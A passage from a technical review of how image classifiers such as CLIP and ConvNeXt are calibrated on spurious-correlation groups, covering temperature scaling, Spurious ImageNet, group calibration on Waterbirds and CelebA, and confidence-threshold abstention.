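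CLIP models with much less training data had far worse calibration. Two ResNet-50 versions trained on 12 and 15 million pairs had an average ECE of about 0.27, and applying the ImageNet temperature reduced it to 0.06 and 0.08. Together with the poor results for LAION-80M, this suggests that more data improves CLIP's calibration up to a point. But the two ResNet-50s also differ from the other models in architecture and data source.

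### Fine-tuning and calibration

Tu and colleagues report that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it more accurate but raised its calibration error on every test set. An earlier version of their study, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), reports that fine-tuning lowered calibration error. But it calls the result a trade-off between calibration and accuracy, which makes sense only if the error rose. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) also cites separate work in which adapted CLIP models were more overconfident than zero-shot ones.

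CLIP's calibration after fine-tuning depends on the method used. Contrastive fine-tuning, which keeps CLIP's original objective of matching images with text, left models overconfident even after temperature scaling. Training a new last layer before fine-tuning the whole network raised calibration error slightly, as did averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, but temperature scaling corrected this. Methods that learn only a prompt or a small added component mostly preserved CLIP's calibration. All these results come from fine-tuning on ImageNet, and fine-tuning on a dataset with one dominant spurious attribute could affect confidence differently.

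### Underconfidence in more recent models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some recent vision models are underconfident. It compared ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, which were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, with three older designs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate, but their average confidence was below their accuracy. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 0.016 compared with 0.021 for the vision transformer.

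Underconfidence can make a model's calibration look robust. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence, and on harder images these drop to 76% and 74%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, even though confidence fell much less than accuracy. Minderer and colleagues had described the same effect in an earlier model family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. They suspected that label smoothing, which trains a network towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct class, had made that family underconfident.

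Because the two biases offset each other, correcting only the first can make calibration worse. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. The difference from CLIP probably comes from the direction of the original bias. Correcting an overconfident model takes a temperature above 1, which also counteracts some of the overconfidence that harder images bring, while the temperature below 1 that an underconfident model needs adds to it.

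Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the architectures on medical images. When they corrupted photographs of skin lesions, ECE rose along with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the stability on ImageNet came from the training, not the architecture. Calibration on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to the same network's calibration after fine-tuning on a small, specialised dataset.

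### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Calibration measures how well confidence scores match accuracy. For finding errors, it also matters whether wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if the scores are random.

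*What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates the difference between calibration and AUROC with two imaginary models that predict stock prices. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, so its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5. The second is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4, but its AUROC is 1, and a user could avoid every error by ignoring answers with confidence below 0.5.

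They then measured both quantities for 523 ImageNet classifiers. Overall, ECE had almost no correlation with the number of parameters. Within individual families the correlations were strong, but their direction varied. As networks in the DLA family grew, their calibration worsened and their ranking improved, while the opposite happened in the XCiT family.

Good ranking didn't require a very large pretraining set. Plex L, a large vision transformer pretrained on four billion images partly to obtain good uncertainty estimates, had an AUROC of 0.877. Eighteen vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is hundreds of times smaller, did better, with AUROCs of up to 0.885. Two of the eighteen had only 22 and 36 million parameters. Distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, improved both ranking and calibration more than pretraining on a larger dataset did.

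CLIP again did well on calibration. Its best version, a ViT-B/32 with a new last layer, had an ECE of 0.013, lower than 96% of the other models. For some CLIP models, though, adding a last layer made calibration worse.

Temperature scaling can also change how predictions rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose the top class for one photograph leads one close rival by 1 logit and all other classes are far behind, giving a confidence of 0.73. For a second photograph, the top class leads each of 999 rivals by 8 logits, giving a confidence of 0.75. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence falls to 0.62 and the second to 0.05, because the 999 rivals together now hold most of the probability. Galil and colleagues found that scaling usually improved AUROC, but tended to lower it for models with a fitted temperature above 1. Scaling also occasionally raised ECE, since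 the temperature is fitted to minimise negative log-likelihood, not ECE.

### Comparing models fairly

Because of these complications, an evaluator comparing a small model with a large one should first set aside labelled images for fitting one temperature per model. Minderer and colleagues fitted on 10,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and tested on the other 40,000. They also excluded the corrupted copies of those 10,000 images from the ImageNet-C tests, so that no model benefited from images used in fitting. The evaluator then keeps each model's temperature the same on every shifted test set, because a developer who meets an unexpected kind of image will not have labelled examples of it.

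The label set has to be the same for all models, since confidence depends on the number of classes. In the example above, a photograph whose top class leads 999 others by 8 logits has a confidence of 0.75. If the same network had only 199 other classes, all still 8 logits behind, its confidence on that photograph would be 0.94. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each contain only 200 of ImageNet's classes, so Minderer and colleagues discard the logits for the other classes before measuring calibration.

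For zero-shot models, the evaluator should also choose the prompts in advance. Tu and colleagues tried seven sets of prompts with a CLIP ViT-B/16. Its accuracy varied from 57% to 60% and its ECE from 0.05 to 0.07, but after temperature scaling its ECE was 0.06 with every set. Prompts written by language models often improved accuracy without improving calibration.

Results from before scaling describe the confidence that a user of the released model will see. Results from after scaling show the miscalibration that remains once a general excess or lack of confidence is removed. Models can rank differently on the two, as ConvNeXt and the older vision transformer do. Comparisons should also calculate ECE the same way throughout and report the negative log-likelihood alongside it, as a check that needs no bins.

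### What one temperature can't correct

A single temperature divides every image's logits by the same number, so it can't separate errors from correct answers that have the same logits. Suppose a network sees a landbird and a waterbird in similar forests and gives both a logit of 4 for "landbird" and 0 for "waterbird". Its confidence is 0.98 in both cases. A temperature of 2 lowers both confidences to 0.88, and a temperature of 4 lowers them to 0.73. Any temperature that lowers the error's confidence below a given threshold does the same to the correct answer's.

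The same problem limits calibration on a whole group. Suppose every answer in a held-out set of 1,000 images has a logit gap of 4. The network is right on 931 of 950 majority images and 19 of 50 minority images, so its overall accuracy is 95%. The best temperature is 1.36, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and makes the overall ECE zero. But accuracy in the minority group is only 38%, so the network is still overconfident there by 57 percentage points, down from 60 before scaling.

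Fitting a temperature on the minority group alone wouldn't solve this, since no temperature can lower two-class confidence to 38%. The evaluator also couldn't tell which new images belong to the group without knowing their labels.

Using a more balanced held-out set shifts the calibration error between groups without removing it. If half the images came from each group, with the same accuracies, overall accuracy would be 68% and the best temperature would be about 5.3. The network would be overconfident by 30 points on the minority and underconfident by 30 points on the majority. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test images come from the same distribution, and changing the mix of groups breaks that assumption even if the images within each group are the same.

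In a two-class task, temperature scaling changes the confidence assigned to each logit gap but not how the answers rank by confidence. At a temperature of 1.36, the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 are the same ones that had at least 0.95 before scaling.

### The shifts missing from these tests

The studies above measure calibration under many kinds of shift, but none of their test sets isolates images in which a usual correlation is reversed. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-V2 was collected by repeating the process used for the original ImageNet. ImageNet-A probably includes some shortcut errors, since its photographs are hard for a ResNet-50, but the calibration results don't separate these errors from others.

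A network that is well calibrated on corrupted images may still be poorly calibrated on images with misleading backgrounds. In the first section's example, the forest outweighed the waterbird by 3 logits, so the network gave the wrong answer a confidence of 0.95. If heavy blur halved both contributions, that confidence would fall to 0.82. A network could therefore become less confident as images deteriorate and still be very confident in the wrong answer when a sharp photograph shows a waterbird in a forest.

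Tu and colleagues used two test sets that single out background. ImageNet-X labels ordinary ImageNet photographs by features such as pose and background, and ImageNet-D contains generated images, with a separate set for backgrounds. They measured accuracy on both test sets but calibration on neither.

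## Measuring how confident the remaining shortcut errors are

Neither a minority group's error rate nor calibration over a whole test set determines how confident the group's errors are. A small mathematical model shows how errors can become rarer while the remaining ones become either less or more confident.

Take a two-class task, and let the lead on an image be the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class. The prediction is wrong when the lead is negative. The size of a negative lead, or wrong lead, determines the confidence of the error. A wrong lead of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, and a wrong lead of 2.2 gives 0.9. Suppose that the leads on a minority group follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

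error rate = Φ(−m/s)

average wrong lead = s × φ(m/s) / Φ(−m/s) − m,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| | Small model | Larger model | Larger model, logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| m and s | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Error rate | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| Average wrong lead | 0.80 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Share of errors with confidence ≥ 0.9 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 11% |
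| Confident errors per 1,000 images | 14 | 0.7 | 18 |

The error rate depends only on the ratio of m to s, which is the same for both larger models. The average wrong lead also depends on the size of s, which we can't infer from an error count. If s grows by more than about half while the error rate falls from 50% to 16%, the remaining errors are more confident on average. The model with doubled logits makes about a third as many errors as the small model, but its errors are more confident on average.

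Logits could realistically double, given the growth that Guo and colleagues described, and a temperature of 2 would exactly undo the doubling. But temperature scaling does not help when average confidence on the remaining errors rises only because the larger model has corrected the easier errors.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose the larger model's lead is 1 higher than the small model's on every image, as might happen if the background lost some of its influence. The small model then also gets wrong every image that the larger one does. On these shared errors, the average wrong lead falls from 1.53 to 0.53. Across all of each model's errors, it falls by only 0.27, because the larger model has corrected the errors in which the small one was least confident. If the larger model's logits are also doubled, the average still falls on the shared errors, from 1.53 to 1.05, but rises from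 0.80 to 1.05 across all of each model's errors.

If scale weakens the shortcut, the wrong class's lead over the correct one should shrink on images that all the models misclassify, once each model's logits are scaled by its own temperature, but if scale only makes errors rarer, that lead should stay about the same. Distinguishing these cases requires the logits for every image in the group, from models that differ in size but not in training data. The confidence of all of a model's errors is still worth reporting, because people who review its answers will encounter all of those errors.

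### Photographs that show only the shortcut

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports a large test of how strongly a shortcut supports a class when the object is missing. It calls a spurious feature harmful if that feature alone can make a classifier predict the class. For example, several ImageNet classifiers label a picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird in it. Of ImageNet's hummingbird training images, 15% show a feeder and another 15% show part of one.

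To find such features, they split each class's logit into contributions from different directions in a network's last-layer features. Each direction captures one way the training images of that class vary. A person then inspected ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

The team chose 100 of these features for a test set called Spurious ImageNet and collected 75 photographs for each that show the feature but not the object. They compared the probability a classifier assigns to the class on these photographs and on ImageNet's test photographs of the real object. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random photograph of the object scores higher than a random photograph of the shortcut alone. It should be close to 1 for a classifier that ignores the shortcut, and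 it is 0.5 if, for example, photographs of feeders score as high as photographs of hummingbirds.

The table gives the average over the 100 features.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
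| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L, CLIP-type | LAION-2B | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP-type | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |

ImageNet-21k pretraining reduced the share of comparisons in which the shortcut outscored the object from 20% to about 9% for ConvNeXt-L and from 15% to 8% for ViT-B. Pretraining on LAION-2B, which is over a hundred times larger than ImageNet-21k, brought no further improvement. Model size did not clearly help either. EVA-G/14, a much larger CLIP-type model with 89.8% accuracy on ImageNet, had a mean AUC of 0.919, almost the same as ViT-B.

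The labels in ImageNet-21k may matter more than its size. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that it has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a model can learn that a feeder is not part of a hummingbird. Even so, some shortcuts remained strong after this pretraining, such as the US flag for "flagpole" and a storefront for "bookshop".

Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k seems to restore some of the reliance on shortcuts. Before fine-tuning, the mean AUC was 0.943 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.931 for ViT-B. Part of this difference may come from the list of classes, since a model with a class for eucalyptus can give that class the probability that would otherwise go to "koala". The CLIP-type models in the table were almost certainly fine-tuned too, because their accuracy is about 12 points above that of the best original zero-shot CLIP model. The results therefore don't cover zero-shot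 classification.

The choice of photographs may favour some models. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers predicted the class. Models that resemble those four will tend to do worse on the test than models with different weaknesses, as with CounterAnimal.

The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. A model that assigns a hummingbird probability of 0.90 to feeders and 0.95 to hummingbirds has a perfect AUC, and so does one that assigns 0.05 and 0.95, but only the first makes confident errors. In a two-class task, doubling every logit would leave the AUC unchanged, so the AUC couldn't distinguish the two larger models in the example above.

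Many of the photographs in Spurious ImageNet also show no object from ImageNet's list of classes, so the classifier has no right answer. A picture of bees on a feeder is closer to a waterbird on land, since "bee" is a possible answer but the classifier responds to the feeder instead. Spurious ImageNet is therefore better evidence of how strong a shortcut is on its own than of how confident a classifier is when the object and the shortcut conflict.

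Neuhaus and colleagues also tested a correction that acts directly on the logits. Where an identified shortcut adds to a class's logit, the correction subtracts that contribution:

corrected logit = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0).

Here f_k(x) is the original logit of class k, and α_l(x) is the contribution of shortcut l. For the ResNet-50 in which the shortcuts were found, the mean AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The gain was much smaller for ConvNeXt-L, from 0.803 to 0.819, and smaller still with ImageNet-21k pretraining, from 0.910 to 0.913. This could mean the shortcuts contribute less to the logits of the better models, but the correction may also transfer poorly because the directions come from a different network.

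### Components inside CLIP

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) found an improvement with model size in zero-shot CLIP. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's internal representation of an image as a sum of simpler components. The autoencoder has 30,000 components, and at most 64 are active for any one image. Some respond to watermarks, for example, and others to car logos.

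A component is relevant to a prompt if switching it off would lower the similarity between the image and the prompt. The team estimated this for each image by multiplying the component's activation by the rate at which the similarity changes with it. To find failures, they ran CLIP ViT-B/16 on a fifth of ImageNet's training images and followed these steps for each class:

1. Record how relevant each component is on about 200 images of the class.
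2. Collect images of other things that match the class's prompt almost as well as its own images do.
3. Flag any component that is at least three standard deviations more relevant on those images than on the class's own.
4. Inspect the flagged images by hand.

This produced 232 cases, but only 57 were spurious correlations. Another 76 came from words with several meanings, such as "crane", and 78 from compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". In the other 21, CLIP responded to text printed in the image. The tests also included 50 shortcuts from Spurious ImageNet, which may be among the 57.

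Dreyer and colleagues measured how well several CLIP models separated true images of each class from the misleading ones. Larger models consistently had a higher AUC. The largest, a ViT-H/14, was trained on DFN-5B, while the ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were trained on a version of DataComp, so we can't attribute its advantage to size alone. The failures were also found by searching on ViT-B/16, which may make that model look worse than the larger ones.

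The results are consistent with the view that scale weakens shortcuts, because a larger model gives the misleading images lower similarities relative to the real ones. But an AUC based on cosine similarities doesn't depend on the scale CLIP multiplies them by, so it can't show whether a misleading image receives a softmax confidence of 0.6 or 0.99.

Better prompts didn't weaken the spurious correlations. CLIP apparently still associates a hummingbird with a feeder when the prompt describes the bird more exactly. Adding longer class descriptions and standard templates raised the AUC by 0.151 for words with several meanings and by 0.117 for printed text, but the change for spurious correlations was −0.005, with a standard error of 0.012.

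CLIP with prompts was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on its image embeddings. Dreyer and colleagues trained one such classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions, and found that it treated a red tint as evidence against melanoma. When they made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. When they trained a second classifier with random changes along the direction for redness, its accuracy on melanomas fell by only about 5 points on the redder images.

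The tint-editing experiment measured accuracy before and after the edit, but it could also measure confidence. The change in a lesion's logits when only the tint changes is the shortcut's contribution to that prediction. Repeating the edit with encoders of different sizes would show whether scale reduces that contribution.

### Calibration of groups in CelebA

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) measures calibration within groups for two image classifiers on CelebA, a vision transformer with 92.1% accuracy and a ResNet with 94.4%. It reports the expected calibration error (ECE) over all images and for the worst group. It also applies temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another.

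| Network | Correction | Overall ECE | ECE of the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | None | 0.017 | 0.061 |
| Vision transformer | Temperature scaling | 0.027 | 0.068 |
| Vision transformer | Platt scaling | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Vision transformer | Platt scaling without full labels | 0.006 | 0.058 |
| ResNet | None | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| ResNet | Temperature scaling | 0.015 | 0.048 |
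| ResNet | Platt scaling | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| ResNet | Platt scaling without full labels | 0.004 | 0.034 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) in the worst group was over three times the overall ECE for both networks. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, as with any worst-group ECE.

The corrections give clearer evidence that overall ECE and the worst group's ECE can change separately. In the rows without full labels, Platt scaling was fitted to examples of one class and a set of unlabelled images. For both networks, this version cut overall ECE by more than half but left the worst group's ECE almost unchanged. Temperature scaling made both measures worse.

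These groups are probably not the usual minority groups in CelebA. In the study, group membership depends only on the image, not its label, so blond men can't be a group when hair colour is the label. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, follow a similar protocol on CelebA with 18 overlapping groups based on facial attributes, such as "male" and "chubby". A group of all men would combine the many who fit the usual correlation between gender and hair colour with the few blond men who don't, and so could hide severe overconfidence on blond men.

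The comparison doesn't test the effect of scale either, because the two networks differ in architecture as well as accuracy. In addition, ECE doesn't measure how confident the networks are when they make errors.

### Overall calibration in SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues report overall ECE and worst-group accuracy in SubpopBench. The table below covers four ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50. One of them, MMD, trains the network to produce similar features for different groups.

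| Training method | Waterbirds ECE | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy | CelebA ECE | CelebA worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.129 | 69.1% | 0.033 | 62.6% |
| MMD | 0.064 | 83.9% | 0.036 | 24.4% |
| Group DRO | 0.091 | 78.6% | 0.080 | 89.0% |
| New last layer on balanced data | 0.071 | 91.0% | 0.089 | 90.4% |

A new last layer nearly halved the ECE on Waterbirds but almost tripled it on CelebA, although it raised worst-group accuracy on both. This may be because minority groups make up half of the Waterbirds test images but under 1% of CelebA's, so fixing their errors improves overall calibration far more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, blond hair is also far more common in the group-balanced training data than in the test set, which probably distorts the layer's confidence on people without blond hair.

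On CelebA, the model trained with MMD was well calibrated overall but severely overconfident on the worst group. Its overall ECE was 0.036, almost the same as with ordinary training. Its accuracy on the worst group was only 24.4%, and since confidence can't be below 50% in a two-class task, it must have been overconfident there by at least 25 points.

Yang and colleagues also tested using calibration to choose among trained models. They compared 14 selection criteria across 12 datasets, and choosing the model with the lowest overall ECE gave the worst result. Its worst-group accuracy was on average 17.9 points below the best available, compared with 10.2 points for the model with the highest overall accuracy.

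Their figures also allow a rough lower limit on the confidence of errors on Waterbirds. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 84.1% and the ECE was 12.9 points. If the network was overconfident at every confidence level, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence was 97.0%. Such overconfidence is likely after ordinary training, but the ECE isn't enough to establish it.

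The average answer was therefore only 3 points short of full confidence. Even if every correct answer had 100% confidence, the 15.9% that were wrong would have fallen short by an average of only 3.0/0.159, or about 19 points. The average confidence of an error was therefore at least 81%. The same calculation for CelebA gives at least 67%.

These limits cover errors in all four groups, though most of the Waterbirds errors are probably in the minority groups. The limits can't be extended to the new last layer, which may have been underconfident. But they suggest that a typical pretrained network makes its Waterbirds errors with high confidence after ordinary fine-tuning.

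### The missing comparison by model size

None of the studies described so far reports how confident models of different sizes are in their wrong answers on minority groups. None reports pretrained models' calibration on each Waterbirds group, or tests whether rescaling CLIP's similarities lowers confidence more for minority-group errors than for correct answers. These studies therefore can't directly establish whether scale makes the remaining shortcut errors less confident.

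A first test would need only existing models and photographs. Wang and colleagues tested five CLIP models, all trained on LAION-2B, on CounterAnimal's 5,926 hard photographs. At the error rates they report, the smallest model makes about 2,800 errors and the largest about 1,400. Those are enough errors to estimate, to within 3 percentage points, what share of each model's errors are confident. An evaluator could fit each model's temperature on ImageNet and then compare the models' wrong leads on the photographs that all five misclassify.

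Many of the errors models make on CounterAnimal are confusions between similar animals, so it would not isolate shortcut errors. Agarwal and colleagues' edited images are better suited to that because they show the same object in 20 settings. For each model, the change in an object's lead between settings would measure the background's contribution, provided that the editing left the object intact.

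## Testing whether a confidence threshold withholds the errors

Developers often deal with unreliable predictions by setting a confidence threshold. If the classifier's confidence is below the threshold, it abstains, and a person or a slower model handles the image. Shortcut errors get through if the classifier is as confident in them as in its correct answers, so measuring what a threshold withholds also tests how confident the classifier is in those errors.

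### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of images that a classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the classifier answers nothing, its selective risk is undefined rather than zero. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network was wrong on 7.1% of the test images. With a threshold on a score closely related to confidence, it answered 84.8% of the images and was wrong on 2.05% of those.

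An evaluator can measure both quantities within a group. If group g makes up a share π_g of the images and has coverage C_g and selective risk R_g, then

overall selective risk = Σ π_g C_g R_g / Σ π_g C_g.

A group has little influence on the overall error rate if it is small or the model rarely answers on its examples. On Waterbirds, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) reports that a softmax threshold halved the overall error rate, from 9.4% at 99% target coverage to 4.7% at 80%. These overall rates don't show whether the error rate fell for waterbirds on land.

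To test a confidence threshold, an evaluator needs to compare the share of a group's errors it withholds with the share of the group's correct answers it withholds. Suppose a classifier gets 700 of 1,000 minority images right and 300 wrong. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Errors withheld | Correct answers withheld | Group coverage | Group selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
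| Mostly errors withheld | 80% | 5% | 72.5% | 8.3% |
| Correct answers withheld just as often | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Confident errors let through | 20% | 50% | 59% | 40.7% |

Group coverage alone doesn't show whether a confidence threshold withholds the errors. If a threshold withholds half of the answers for a minority group, it may have withheld the errors, or it may have withheld errors and correct answers at the same rate. Selective risk, the error rate among the answers that remain, falls below the group's original 30% only if the threshold withholds a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers.

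### Abstention on five datasets

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested confidence thresholds on five datasets with known spurious correlations. They defined the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before the model abstained on any examples.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Worst-group accuracy as coverage fell |
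|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | Rose slightly, then fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on an X-ray | Support device, such as a chest tube | Rose slightly, then fell |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

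Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. On CelebA, however, accuracy fell for the worst group, because the more confident answers in that group were more likely to be wrong. On MultiNLI, accuracy rose for every group, but the gap between groups widened. When coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The threshold cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group and by over three quarters in the next worst.

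Jones and colleagues repeated the tests with a different measure of confidence, based on how much a prediction varies when random parts of the network are switched off, and found similar patterns. They used ResNet-50 for CelebA and Waterbirds, DenseNet-121 for X-rays and BERT for text. These networks had only modest pretraining compared with CLIP, so the results don't show how abstention works after large-scale pretraining.

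### Signed margins and the group-agnostic reference

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues plotted the signed margin of every prediction. For two classes, they define confidence as ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the softmax score of the chosen class. This is half the gap between the logits, so it is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 1.5 when p is 0.95. The signed margin is this number for a correct answer and its negative for a wrong one. A threshold of 1 withholds every prediction with a signed margin between −1 and 1, leaving the confident correct answers above 1 and the confident errors below −1.

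In all five datasets, the worst group had disproportionately many large negative margins, so shortcut errors in these modestly pretrained networks were common and often confident.

Jones and colleagues also constructed a group-agnostic reference to measure how much a group should benefit from a threshold. The reference keeps the same total numbers of correct and wrong answers as the real classifier but picks them at random, without regard to group. Suppose a threshold keeps 80% of all correct answers and 40% of all errors. In a group with 60 correct answers and 40 errors, the reference keeps 48 correct answers and 16 errors, for an accuracy of 75%. If the real threshold keeps 42 correct answers and 28 errors in that group, accuracy stays at 60%, so the threshold does not help the group even though it raises average accuracy.

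The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. Constructing the reference requires the correct labels, so no one could deploy it. It only spreads the benefit of abstention evenly across groups, so it doesn't especially favor the worst one.

Matching the reference is hard when groups start with very different error rates. Jones and colleagues prove that to match it, the worst group must have enough predictions with margins near zero, where the classifier is almost undecided. If the worst group has an error rate of 40% and the others 5%, these predictions must be at least eight times as common in the worst group as elsewhere. They also prove that a group does no better than the reference at any threshold if its margins follow the same bell-shaped distribution as the other groups' margins but shifted downwards.

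### When abstention lowers a group's accuracy

Another of their theorems applies when a group's signed margins are symmetric around their average and satisfy a technical condition on the tail, which the normal distribution meets. If the classifier's accuracy in the group starts at 50% or higher, raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of its answers there, and if it starts below 50%, raising the threshold never improves it.

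Suppose the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If their average is 0.5, accuracy is 69% without abstention and 82% at a threshold of 1. If the average is −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%, because most of the correct answers have margins close to zero and the threshold keeps only 22% of them but 45% of the errors.

The theorem fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy was below 50% before any threshold was applied. It doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where accuracy started above 50% but the margins had a long tail of confident errors. Moderate thresholds removed some uncertain errors, but stricter thresholds left mainly the confident errors.

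In a two-class task, doubling every logit or applying temperature scaling doesn't change the predictions' confidence ranking, so accuracy at each level of coverage stays the same. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion more generally.

### Equalizing accuracy before abstaining

Jones and colleagues therefore tried reducing the differences between groups before applying a threshold. When they trained the networks with group DRO, worst-group accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell. It rose at a rate close to the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The training also made the groups' margin distributions much more alike, although group DRO does not directly aim for this.

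Accuracy still dropped in two MultiNLI groups at very low coverage. Of the 20 examples from those groups with the most confident predictions, 17 had incorrect labels, so some of the predictions counted as errors were probably correct.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, point out that group DRO gives no direct control over groups missing from its training labels. They prove that leaving out a group can raise the model's error on that group above what ordinary training would give. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut therefore can't count on group DRO to make a confidence threshold safe.

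### An audit of frozen CLIP and SigLIP models

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, November 2026) tested abstention directly in three zero-shot models: OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B, and SigLIP ViT-B/16. The main confidence score was the logit margin, the difference between the two highest class logits. With two classes, it ranks predictions in the same order as softmax confidence.

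On Waterbirds, the main version of the test used the names of 200 bird species as prompts and pooled the species logits into "waterbird" and "landbird". A second version used only the two class names. The audit had the following steps:

1. Fix the encoder, prompts, confidence scores and target coverages before looking at the test results.
2. Calculate each score on a separate set of images, and set the threshold so that the model answers the target share of them. This step needs no labels.
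3. Apply the same threshold to every test image, whatever its group.
4. Measure coverage and selective risk overall and in each group. The coverage gap is overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-covered group.
5. Report worst-group risk only if every group has at least 25 answered images, and compare it with the group-agnostic reference.
6. Resample the test images within each group 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty.
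7. Mix the margin with random noise in 11 proportions, to see whether another score does better than noise at evening out coverage.
8. Change the backgrounds of the Waterbirds images and measure how far the scores move.

Sahoo and colleagues ran an earlier version on the Waterbirds test set while checking their code, but they report that they changed no settings because of it.

The table gives the results with species prompts at a target coverage of 80%. Maximum logit is an alternative confidence score that uses only the winning class's logit. The worst group is the one with the highest error rate among its answers, which may not be the group with the lowest coverage.

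| Model | Score | Overall coverage | Coverage gap (points) | Overall selective risk | Worst-group selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Margin | 80.3% | 13.3 | 9.8% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Maximum logit | 79.9% | 4.2 | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| LAION CLIP | Margin | 81.9% | 22.0 | 7.3% | 25.7% |
| LAION CLIP | Maximum logit | 79.7% | 4.0 | 9.2% | 25.4% |
| SigLIP | Margin | 80.5% | 15.6 | 1.5% | 5.3% |
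| SigLIP | Maximum logit | 81.3% | 6.2 | 3.0% | 7.1% |

With the margin as the confidence score, the models answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often on the least-covered group than on the whole test set. A randomly chosen bird on its usual background had a larger margin than a randomly chosen bird on the unusual background 69% to 75% of the time, so these models are less confident on many mismatched images.

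However, much of this drop in confidence occurs on correct answers. When Sahoo and colleagues looked only at correct predictions, the bird on its usual background still had the larger margin 67% to 72% of the time. A threshold on the margin therefore tends to withhold correct answers about mismatched birds before correct answers about matched ones.

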